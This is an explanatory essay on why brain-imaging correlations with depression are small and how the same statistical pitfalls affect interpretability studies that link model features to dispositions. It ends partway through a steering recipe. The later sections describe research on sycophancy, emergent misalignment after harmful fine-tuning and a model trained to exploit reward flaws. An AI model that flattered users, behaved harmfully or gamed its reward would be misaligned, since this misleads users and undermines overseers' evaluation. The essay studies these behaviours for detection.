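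A clinical trial with 35 patients may be large enough to show that a drug changes a brain connection on average. But using scans to predict which patients will benefit most means relating differences between their brains to differences in outcome. If the correlation is 0.10, detecting it takes nearly 800 patients on the drug.

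## What the small effects mean for psychiatric diagnosis and symptoms

Even if a study of thousands of people measures a correlation precisely, a psychiatrist has to decide about one patient at a time. Suppose researchers scan equal numbers of people with and without depression and find that a brain measure correlates with the diagnosis at r. Converting r to Cohen's d gives the distance between the two groups' averages. If the measure follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the best cut-off lies halfway between the averages, and

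accuracy = Φ(d/2) and overlap = 2Φ(−d/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Accuracy is the share of people on the correct side of the cut-off, so guessing gives 50%. Overlap is the area that the two curves have in common.

The last column of the table applies the same cut-off to a population in which 10% of people are depressed.

| Correlation with diagnosis | d | Overlap | Accuracy | Chance of depression after a positive result |
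|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 95% | 52% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 84% | 58% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 56% | 72% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 2.67 | 18% | 91% | 53% |

If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have depression, and scan results correlate with depression at 0.06, a positive scan raises a person's chance of having it from 10% to 11%. At a correlation of 0.20, the scan would flag 58 of the 100 depressed people, but also 377 of the 900 others. Even at 0.80, the top of the range that researchers once assumed, nearly half of the positive results would be wrong.

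A very unusual scan is only slightly more informative. If the correlation is 0.20, someone whose brain measure is two standard deviations beyond the cut-off has about a 20% chance of being depressed. Fewer than one person in 50 has a value that extreme.

### How alike depressed and healthy brains are

Depression is a good test of these calculations because researchers have scanned many patients. In *Quantifying Deviations of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (2022), Winter, Leenings and colleagues compared 861 people with current or past depression and 948 healthy people from two German cities. Both sites used the same interviews and closely matched scanning protocols, so differences in method could not easily hide an effect.

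For each type of scan, the team searched for the single measure that differed most between patients and controls. On these measures, the two groups overlapped by 87% to 95%, and a cut-off classified 54% to 56% of people correctly. The preprint, *More Alike Than Different* (2021), reports a slightly narrower range of overlaps but gives more detail on each measure.

| Measure with the largest difference | Variance explained | Overlap | Accuracy |
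|---|---|---|---|
| White-matter link between two frontal regions | 0.4% | 95% | 53.5% |
| Volume of the right cortex | 0.9% | 92% | 54% |
| Frontal activity while matching faces | 1.1% | 92% | 54% |
| Resting connection between visual and movement regions | 1.7% | 89% | 55% |
| Polygenic score for depression | 3.2% | 86% | 58% |
| Childhood maltreatment (questionnaire) | 19% | 56–57% | 71% |
| Social support (questionnaire) | 21% | 56–57% | 71% |

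The overlap and accuracy for cortical volume and face matching were calculated with the formulas above, and the other values come from the preprint. For the white-matter link and the resting connection, the formulas give overlaps within half a percentage point of those reported.

The team wanted an upper limit, so they picked the largest difference, which overstates its size. The strongest resting connection had a correlation of about 0.13 with diagnosis. But with 4,950 connections and 1,345 people with usable scans, chance alone would make the largest correlation about 0.10 if the connections were independent. No difference in brain measures was significant after the team corrected for multiple tests.

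Restricting the analysis to patients with more severe illness changed little. Among patients with at least two hospital stays for depression, the overlap was still at least 85% for every type of scan. Accuracy reached 59%, but this group was smaller, so the largest difference expected by chance is bigger.

The two questionnaires separated the groups much better than any scan did. Depression itself may cause part of that advantage, since depressed people may feel less supported or remember their childhood more negatively.

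### Combining all the scans

The same group then tested whether a pattern across many brain features could identify people with depression, which single features could not. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), Winter, Blanke and colleagues trained and cross-validated 4 million models on data from 1,801 people in the same cohort. Average accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, depending on the type of scan and the method.

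An accuracy of 62% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29 between the model's score and the diagnosis. In a population where 10% of people are depressed, someone the model classified as depressed would have a 15% chance of being depressed. The true accuracy is probably a little lower, because 62% is the best result from a very large search.

In the preprint by Winter, Blanke and colleagues, resting-state scans gave the best results. Combining the types of scan did not help, which suggests that they carry overlapping information or little information at all. The models identified patients with more severe symptoms more often, and also those who took more medication, so they may have partly detected the effects of treatment. More severely ill patients tend to take more drugs, however, and the analysis cannot separate the two explanations.

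### Larger studies from 2026

A larger sample has not produced a better classifier. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2026) used structural scans of 7,012 people from 31 sites. A deep-learning model was 51% accurate and a simpler model 53% on sites that had contributed no training data.

Accuracy rose to 58% and 55% when people from every site were in both the training and the test data. If one hospital contributes mostly patients and another mostly healthy volunteers, a model can predict the diagnosis from differences between scanners. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder* (2024), an earlier analysis, reported accuracy of about 62% before removing differences between sites and about 52% after. Winter's 62% is harder to attribute to site differences, because the results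 were similar within each of the two German sites.

Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues (2026), in *Applying machine-learning and deep-learning to predict depression from brain MRI*, estimated how much accuracy could improve with larger samples. They trained a linear model on over 400,000 voxels of grey matter from 987 UK Biobank participants with a record of depression and 3,934 without. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen participant with a record of depression gets a higher score than a randomly chosen participant without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

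In 2,422 other participants, the AUC was 0.57, which corresponds to about 55% accuracy at the best cut-off. A deep-learning model reached only 0.53. A polygenic score reached 0.65, and adding the brain model raised this to 0.66.

The team also estimated that all the voxels together accounted for 6.1% of the variance in depression. A linear model based on grey matter could therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.64, or about 60% accuracy, however many people researchers scanned. The 6.1% estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%. Even at 11%, the maximum AUC would be about 0.69. The limit does not apply to functional scans or scans of white matter, which might contain other information.

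Depressed and healthy brains do appear to differ on average. *Vertex-wise cortical abnormalities in major depressive disorder from 64 cohorts* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,736 patients with 6,538 controls and found significantly thinner cortex in patients in many regions. In a sample that large, a difference of d = 0.10 would be more than five standard errors from zero, but the groups' distributions would overlap by 96%.

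### Are the diagnoses and questionnaires at fault?

Researchers offer three main explanations for such small effects, and all three could be partly right. One is that brain circuits matter, but diagnoses and symptom scores poorly describe what goes wrong in them.

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two patients may share only one symptom. Winter and colleagues cite Fried and Nesse, who found more than 1,000 symptom profiles among about 3,700 depressed patients. Only about 2% of the patients had the most common profile.

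If a diagnosis combines different illnesses, brain differences specific to one of them would be diluted. Suppose a diagnosis covers four equally common conditions, and one of them shifts a brain measure by d = 0.8 while the other three leave it unchanged. The average difference between patients and controls would then be 0.2, and the two groups' distributions would overlap by about 92%. The patients would also vary more than the controls. *Decomposing neuroanatomical heterogeneity in depression* (2026) found more variation in cortical thickness among patients, in a sample of 5,146 people, and suggests that the diagnosis may combine conditions with distinct pathologies. But patients also differ in their treatment and the length of their illness, which could add variation even if they all had the same condition.

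A related problem is that clinicians often disagree about who has depression. Winter's team used the attenuation formula to estimate how accurate their models would be if diagnosis were perfectly reliable. They assumed that its actual reliability was 0.28, a figure from research on agreement between clinicians. With this correction, the accuracy of the best single type of scan rose from 61.5% to 71.8%. Winter and colleagues consider this a minor gain. It nearly doubles the margin over chance, but 72% is still too low for diagnosis. The real gain would probably be smaller, since their structured interviews should have been more reliable than 0.28.

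Studying more uniform groups of patients did not improve accuracy either. It stayed at about 62% when the team analysed only acutely ill patients, only patients with recurrent episodes, or only people aged 24 to 28. This is some evidence against the idea that accuracy is low mainly because one diagnosis covers different illnesses, but the models were trained on fewer people, and grouping patients by age or number of episodes may not separate those illnesses.

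### Does MRI miss the relevant biology?

Winkler, Pine and Linke, responding to the 2022 analysis of 50,000 people, argued that the traits psychiatrists care about may not show up in anything existing scanners measure. If so, scanning more people would mainly make trivial effects statistically significant. They called for more reliable measures of behaviour and new ways to examine living brain tissue, but did not object to large samples as such.

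They also noted that although Marek and colleagues had found correlations of about the same size in three datasets, this doesn't show that the same brain connections were involved.

Winkler and his co-authors went further, writing that the data seemed to suggest an absence of effects. That is too strong, because some of the ABCD correlations replicated. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that MRI misses much of what matters. Each voxel in the ABCD functional scans was 2.4 mm across and contained hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and an ordinary scan cannot show how the synapses between them work.

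The genetic results fit this view. According to Jiang and colleagues, twin studies attribute 35% to 40% of the variation in risk of depression to genes, and the genes involved tend to be active in parts of the frontal cortex. Grey matter accounted for only 6%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, and genes can also act through experience, but there may well be inherited brain differences that a structural scan cannot detect.

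Different ways of analysing existing scans might also reveal stronger effects. Scimex's *Depression could be associated with a larger brain network* reports that the frontostriatal salience network was nearly twice as large in most of 141 depressed patients as in 37 healthy people. The expansion was stable over time and could be detected in children before they developed symptoms. A difference that large would be far more useful than the ones in Winter's data. But the control group was small, and the researchers say more studies are needed before the network could serve as a marker of risk.

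### Or are many small effects all there is?

The third explanation is that the measurements are sound and psychiatric traits depend on many brain features that each contribute very little. Marek and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They found the strongest 10% of associations spread across both sensorimotor cortex and the association cortex involved in more complex thought, and concluded that the links lie in widely distributed circuits. They also suggested that biology may limit how strong any single link can be.

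The depression results look similar. Jiang's team split their model into 150 brain regions and tested each one separately. At p < 0.05, 17 regions were related to depression, compared with seven or eight expected by chance. None passed the correction for 150 tests, although the whole-brain score clearly did better than chance.

Thousands of genetic variants each slightly change the risk of depression, and twin studies imply that their combined effect is large, so polygenic scores could still improve considerably. The estimated total for grey matter is much smaller, at about 6% of the variance in depression. If that is right, depression could involve thousands of tiny structural differences, and a model that measured every one perfectly would still be a poor diagnostic test.

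The three explanations lead to different research priorities. If diagnoses are the main problem, existing scans should predict specific symptoms or the later course of illness better than they predict depression as a whole. If the scans are the problem, a new brain measure should produce stronger links with the same diagnoses and sample size. If the effects are small and numerous, better measures will help only modestly, and progress will come mainly from larger samples, up to whatever the biological limit is.

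### Was it a mistake to look for circuits?

The weak correlations may seem to show that the Research Domain Criteria's shift in attention from diagnostic categories to brain circuits was a mistake, because if circuits cause symptoms, people with different symptoms should have noticeably different circuits.

However, much of the evidence relies on the categories and questionnaires that the framework was meant to improve on. Winter, Jiang and Goya-Maldonado all tried to predict a conventional diagnosis. Their failure is compatible with Cuthbert and Insel's original complaint that such diagnoses group different illnesses together. Earlier meta-analyses also fit this complaint. According to *Multimodal Abnormalities of Brain Structure and Function in Major Depressive Disorder* (2020), they had found no brain locations on which studies of depression agreed, apart from effects shared with other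 diagnoses.

Scans could predict diagnoses poorly because the diagnoses are badly drawn or because circuits are a poor way to understand mental illness, so poor prediction doesn't vindicate the Research Domain Criteria. Cognitive ability, which researchers measure with direct tests, has stronger links to the brain than symptoms do, but even those links are weak. Winter and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no attempt to redefine psychiatric phenotypes for neuroscience, including the Research Domain Criteria, had yet made substantial progress.

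A more basic problem with the inference is that a brain change can cause symptoms in everyone and still correlate only weakly with symptoms across people. Imagine that every depressive episode begins when the strength of one connection rises by 1 unit. Healthy people differ widely in this connection, with a standard deviation of 5 units, and each scan has a measurement error of 0.5 units. Comparing depressed people with healthy people would give d = 0.2, with 92% overlap between the groups, and a single scan would classify people correctly 54% of the time. A psychiatrist who also had a scan from when the person was well could check whether the connection had risen by more than half a unit. With the same cause and the same scanner, that test would be right 76% of the time.

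Different brain changes can also lead to the same symptom. Winkler and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which young people with similar clinical problems had quite different changes in connectivity. If one person's insomnia comes from an overactive stress response and another's from a disrupted body clock, neither cause will correlate strongly with insomnia across a large group, even though both people's insomnia has a cause in the brain.

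Weak correlations are much stronger evidence against using a single MRI scan, with today's methods, to diagnose depression or place a patient on a symptom scale than they are against the circuit approach. Diagnosis still relies entirely on clinical evaluation, as Paris Brain Institute's *Structural MRI alone cannot diagnose depression* (2026) notes. A fairer test of the circuit approach would follow patients over time and compare how well circuit measures and conventional diagnoses predict outcomes both sides care about, such as who relapses or which treatment works.

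## Whether correlations between interpretability features and model dispositions are inflated too

AI researchers also look for internal measurements that correlate with behaviour. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent. Some hope to find internal signs of a disposition, a stable tendency such as flattering users, because behavioural tests can miss tendencies that rarely show.

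A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to represent a concept. One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a simple model that uses the activations to predict a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Another is to average the activations when a model shows a trait and subtract the average when it doesn't. Anthropic calls the result a persona vector and has extracted them for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and hallucination (making things up).

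A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. It is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of thousands or millions. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the usual training goal as minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|f|,

where x is the original activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of them, f is the strength of each feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ridge regression also penalises size, but penalising absolute values pushes most features to exactly zero.

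A study that correlates a feature with a disposition across models has the same form as a brain-wide association study (BWAS). For example, a researcher could measure the average strength of a flattery feature in each of ten models, count how often each one flatters users, and correlate the two.

### Counting models instead of prompts

A researcher can ask one model thousands of questions in an afternoon and estimate precisely how often it flatters users. But the answers are weak evidence about other models, just as scanning one person a hundred times is weak evidence about other people.

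Even within one model, answers to the same prompt are not independent, because they share its topic and difficulty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one case. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The estimate would have stayed the same, but its standard error would have looked less than a tenth of its true size.

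The same reasoning applies to answers from the same model. If k models each answer m prompts, the effective sample size is

n_eff = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same model. With 10 models, 1,000 prompts each and ρ = 0.5, this gives 10,000 / 500.5, or about 20. For estimating the average rate of flattery across models, 10,000 answers are worth about as much as 20 answers from 20 different models. Cutting the prompts from 1,000 to 10 per model lowers the effective sample size only to 18. Asking 50 models 20 questions each takes a tenth as many answers and is worth 95 cases.

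A correlation across models is more prone to sampling error, because ten models provide only ten data points. Extra prompts make each point more accurate, as longer scans do in a BWAS. If a model's score has a reliability of 0.5 with one prompt, its average score has a reliability of 0.91 with ten prompts and 0.999 with a thousand. But the sampling error of the correlation still depends on the number of models, and for two unrelated scores measured on ten models, the standard error is 0.33.

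*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a study can have a large sample of answers but a small sample of models. It compared 1,200 answers in each of two conditions and found a highly significant difference in sycophancy of 12.8 percentage points. But a further test depended on a correlation across its six models, which was −0.16 with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. The paper rightly calls this result inconclusive. Detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power would have taken about 29 models.

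Models are also less independent than people in a random sample. Many are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, meaning that developers trained that model further on different data. Others come from the same company and share most of their training data. Ten such models could provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

### What a search through thousands of features finds by chance

Suppose a researcher has ten independent models and an SAE with 16,384 features, none of which is related to flattery. With ten models, a feature's correlation with flattery is significant at p < 0.05 if it is stronger than 0.63. If the features are independent of one another, about 800 will pass this threshold, and the strongest correlation will typically be around 0.94.

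The table shows how this changes with the number of models. All the correlations ignore sign.

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation, one feature | Typical strongest chance correlation, 16,384 features | Smallest significant correlation after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

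Real SAE features overlap, so a search involves fewer independent tests than there are features. But even if the 16,384 features were equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, the largest correlation arising by chance across ten models would still be about 0.88.

Searching can also mislead researchers who study a single model. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) picked one SAE feature for each of the Big Five personality traits by comparing responses high in the trait with responses low in it. It then checked the features on paraphrased text. The gap in the feature's activity between these responses fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness. The other three gaps changed by less than 7%. Paraphrasing is only a partial check because the new text keeps the old content, just as splitting scanner runs keeps the same volunteers.

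### When ten models are enough

Correlations between features and dispositions could be much stronger than those in a BWAS. People's brains and personalities vary for many reasons, most of which have small effects. Developers can train one model to flatter and another not to, which creates a large difference in the models' behaviour and probably in their internals too. Comparing such models is closer to comparing people with and without a brain lesion than to comparing healthy volunteers.

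If the true correlation is 0.8 and the researcher chose the feature beforehand, the sample-size formula gives (2.80 / 1.10)² + 3, or about 10 models for 80% power. But in a search through 16,384 features across ten models, about 90 unrelated features would have correlations stronger than 0.8 by chance, so the real one would not stand out. With a Bonferroni correction, the search would need nearly 30 models. A true correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 models for a feature chosen beforehand and 320 for a search with the same correction.

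*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, a disposition that arises when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the models before and after. They ranked the features by their average rise in activity across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the model with each of these features by adding it to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

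One of those ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That could happen by chance. A feature that ranked nine misaligned and nine aligned models at random would put all the misaligned ones on top once in 48,620 tries, so about 43 of 2.1 million unrelated features would do so. The researchers had also used some of the same models to choose the feature, which is the nonindependence error that Vul and colleagues described.

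Other evidence for the feature is better. Its activity rose the tenth most of all 2.1 million features, and steering with it changed behaviour. It was also more active in a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward, although that model showed no misalignment on the main behavioural test. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misalignment training also amplified features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models. A strong link between features and an installed disposition therefore looks plausible, but these results don't establish whether it holds for dispositions that developers did not deliberately create.

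### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a cautionary 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they did not correct for multiple tests, a standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper also cites Vul and colleagues on inflated correlations and Marek and colleagues on small samples, and argues that interpretability needs similar statistical reforms.

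Its equivalent of the salmon is BERT, an early language model, with every weight set at random. The network had learned nothing, but several components of its activations correlated significantly with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The analysis used 300 sentences and was deliberately not corrected for multiple tests. A correction would probably have removed these results.

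A correction would not have helped in the harder cases. The researchers trained probes on each layer of the normal BERT and of 100 randomised copies, then calculated

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that did at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model detected sentiment much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative sentiment. Better-than-chance accuracy is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, though the result doesn't rule it out.

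Two other tests were more favourable to the trained models. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on the middle layers of BERT than on those of its randomised copies. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial representation of the words already explained about 45% of the variance in these coordinates. Randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised versions.

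The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. The last column of the table gives comparable problems from brain research.

| Failure | What goes wrong in interpretability | Comparable problem in a BWAS |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Results change with the dataset or random seed, or nobody corrects for multiple tests | Small samples give contradictory correlations |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A straight line cannot describe a curved relation |
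| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A model can put the weight on either of two near-identical connections |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is not about what the researchers conclude | A scan predicts neighbourhood, and researchers credit intelligence |

More data mainly reduces estimation error. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem, since researchers may have no basis for choosing between explanations however many prompts they use. Mismatched claims seem to be common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classified 186 claims from interpretability research and found that 47% to 54% used stronger causal language than their methods supported. The people and language models classifying the claims agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

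Testing against randomised networks takes little compute, since 20 copies are enough to reach p < 0.05. But these experiments sampled sentences from one trained model at a time, so they do not test whether a feature tracks a disposition across models. To test that, a researcher could shuffle the disposition scores among the models many times, repeat the entire search after each shuffle, and check how often the best shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one.

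### False discoveries among SAE features

Enkhbayar controlled for multiple tests differently. He took the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M and looked for those related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

For every feature, the method creates a synthetic "knockoff". The knockoffs correlate with one another and with the real features in the same way as the real features do, but they contain no extra information about sentiment. A regression then predicts sentiment from all the real features and all the knockoffs together. Each feature's score is

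W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score below their knockoffs by a wide margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones score above theirs by the same margin. Enkhbayar set the margin so that the estimated share of false discoveries was at most 10%, and 129 features passed, of which about 13 could be false.

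He concludes that roughly a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise. Calling the rest noise is too strong, because a feature can fail when the sample is too small to detect it or when the regression gives the weight to a similar feature. The 10% guarantee is also approximate, because the method modelled the features as normally distributed, and SAE features are zero most of the time.

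Knockoffs could reduce false discoveries in research on dispositions too, but not with ten models. Enkhbayar needed more sentences than features to estimate how the features were related. A study across models would need more models than features, or a much shorter list of features.

### How repeatable features and their labels are

Choosing a feature beforehand avoids searching many features for a correlation, but researchers usually choose it by reading a description of what it represents. When there are thousands of features, one language model usually writes the descriptions and another scores each description by how well it predicts when its feature is active.

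In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested the reliability of four such scores, using about 250 features from each of two models. When only the random draw of example texts changed, reliability fell to between −0.08 and 0.18 for three scores and at most 0.35 for the fourth. For comparison, the reliability of connectivity in the ABCD data was 0.48. The ten best-described features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than chance would produce, and sometimes less.

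This problem did not show up in the average scores. For one measure, the mean stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. The Stroop and flanker tasks have the same weakness. Rewording the descriptions mattered much less, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.93 for two of the scores. The choice of texts mattered more than the type of SAE, so published comparisons between SAEs may partly reflect differences in how researchers scored them.

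The features an SAE learns can also depend on chance, because its weights start at random values set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed and matched their features as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of 131,000 features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

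Many of the unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so being easy to interpret does not make a feature reproducible. Overlap was higher for smaller SAEs and an older type, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

More reassuringly, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features, which recur across sparse autoencoders (SAEs), carry most of the useful signal, and that removing an unstable one makes little difference. Groups of unstable features often cover the same small subspace of the activations in every SAE but divide it up differently. Similarly, the predictions of brain-wide models are more stable than their weights on individual connections. A researcher who cannot find a particular feature in a second SAE could therefore test whether the same subspace still predicts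 the disposition.

A feature can also become inactive when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that was active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase. In GPT-2, the rate for common features was 0.96 or higher. For rare features it was 0.65 in a small SAE and 0.585 in a larger one. The loss came mainly from allowing more features to be active at once, which crowded weak features near the cut-off. Averaging over many prompts should reduce this noise. It will not help if the representation changes systematically, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently when a prompt gives them a different persona.

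### Generalising from one model

Most interpretability research examines one model or a handful. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that researchers rarely say which population of models their findings are meant to describe. It is also unclear what it would mean for two models to have "the same" mechanism. Researchers can compare roughly the same place in everyone's brain, but the numbering of components within a layer of a language model is arbitrary, so component 5 in one model need not correspond to component 5 in another.

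Trott suggests that mechanisms could match in five ways: they could do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the model's weights or activations. He tested timing and depth in four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each trained with different random seeds. He looked for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding word. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier words a model draws on.

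These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four model sizes, and a curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the best head focused on the preceding word. Their depth varied more than their timing. The heads appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models.

This is good evidence that the mechanism is common among Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data. But it resembles brain mapping more than a BWAS, because it describes what the models share and cannot explain why some models flatter users more than others do.

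### Correlations across many models

Nobody appears to have measured correlations between features and dispositions across a large population of language models, as Marek and colleagues did for brain and behaviour across people. Researchers therefore don't know whether a typical correlation is closer to 0.06 or 0.6, or how much published correlations shrink in new models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended persona vectors to 53 traits, but adding traits does not reduce the sampling error from having few models.

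*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) illustrates how uncertain the existing correlations are. Using data from 272 students, the researchers gave 14 models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to predict the same student's answers to six others. Larger models tended to exaggerate the correlations between traits, such as the link between loneliness and low life satisfaction. The researchers also extracted a direction for each of 16 traits and measured how well the arrangement of these directions matched the correlations between the traits in people.

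Models with a better internal match tended to exaggerate more, with a correlation of 0.68. The 95% interval is about 0.23 to 0.89 if the 14 models are treated as independent, but they are paired versions of seven base models from only two families, so the true uncertainty is greater. The correlation also depends heavily on three large models trained to follow instructions, the only ones with a clear internal match.

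Hsu and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.90, among the seven instruction-trained models, with a confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98. The three largest of these models also exaggerated the most, so size could explain much of the link in this group. Adjusting for size across all 14 models left the correlation at 0.69, but that adjustment is imprecise with so few models. In the study's favour, it correlated one overall measure with behaviour instead of searching thousands of features.

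Release date could also confound such correlations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found that newer models write less cooperatively, using fewer words such as "we" and "please" (r = −0.68), and plan more (r = 0.42). If an internal feature had a correlation of −0.6 with release date for unrelated reasons, it would have a correlation of about 0.41 (−0.6 × −0.68) with cooperative writing.

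The closest equivalent to a population study uses tiny models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The researchers then tested each network on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, to see which rule it followed.

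They used attention heads' behaviour on ordinary strings to predict which rule a network followed. Some heads singled out places where more brackets had closed than opened, which matters only for the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of the networks that followed it had such a head.

The table shows how well each kind of information predicted the rule in held-out networks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

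| Information used | AUC, random split | AUC, training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, a network's training settings, such as the number of layers, predicted the rule better than internal measurements did. The settings were a confounder because they influenced both the heads and the rule. But they were almost useless for predicting the rule in networks with a new combination of settings, while the internal measurements still worked.

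Li and colleagues also studied 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. A head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted with an AUC of 0.76 which grammatical rule a network followed. Settings could not explain this result, because they were the same for all the networks, which differed essentially only in their random seeds.

With groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and the table's values of 0.73 and 0.85 to about 0.4 and 0.6. All three correlations are far above 0.16, the strongest that replicated in the ABCD data. The comparison favours the networks, because they had at most 19 million parameters and the tasks pushed them towards one of two distinct rules, whereas a disposition such as flattery varies by degree and depends on the situation. The heads also do not necessarily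 cause the behaviour they predict, since disabling one common type made the bracket networks follow the nesting rule more often.

A similar study of dispositions would be easiest with fine-tuned versions of one base model, because a single SAE could measure the same features in all of them. Suppose researchers trained 400 versions on varied data, found the features that correlated most strongly with a disposition in 200 of them, and measured those correlations again in the other 200. The strongest of 16,384 features unrelated to the disposition would have a correlation of about 0.29 in the first half, but its correlation in the second half would usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14. A feature with a true correlation of 0.4 would stay near 0.4. The result would apply only to versions of that base model, so researchers would need to repeat the study with other base models to generalise further.

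## Testing model dispositions by intervention instead of correlation

AI researchers can change a model directly instead of relying on existing differences between models. For example, they can strengthen a flattery feature inside one model, ask it the same questions as before and count how often it now flatters. If flattery increases, the model's age, maker and training data cannot explain the change, because they stayed the same.

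*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability is in a better position than other sciences because researchers can inspect the whole system, change any part of it and build comparison networks that lack the mechanism they are studying.

| What researchers can do with a model | Problem it eases in brain imaging | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read every activation exactly | Scanner noise | Results still depend on the choice of prompts |
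| Run the same input again from the same starting point | People tire, move and remember the first session | Models usually choose words partly at random, so answers vary |
| Change one feature directly | Confounding by income, sleep or head motion | The change can have side effects later in the network |
| Retrain with a new random seed | Small samples, and no way to repeat a childhood | Training a large model again is very expensive |
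| Build a network without the mechanism | No comparable brain that is known to lack it | Researchers must decide what else the network should keep |

Retraining also allows randomised experiments on where a disposition comes from. A researcher could train ten copies of a small model on flattering conversations and ten on neutral ones, with a different seed for each copy. With large models, researchers usually have to fine-tune copies of one existing model instead.

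### How steering and ablation work

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes. Researchers first need to find the direction. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, describe a typical recipe, which they applied to a small Llama model:

1. Another language model writes five pairs of instructions. For empathy, one instruction in a pair asks for compassion and the other for detachment. It also writes 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job.
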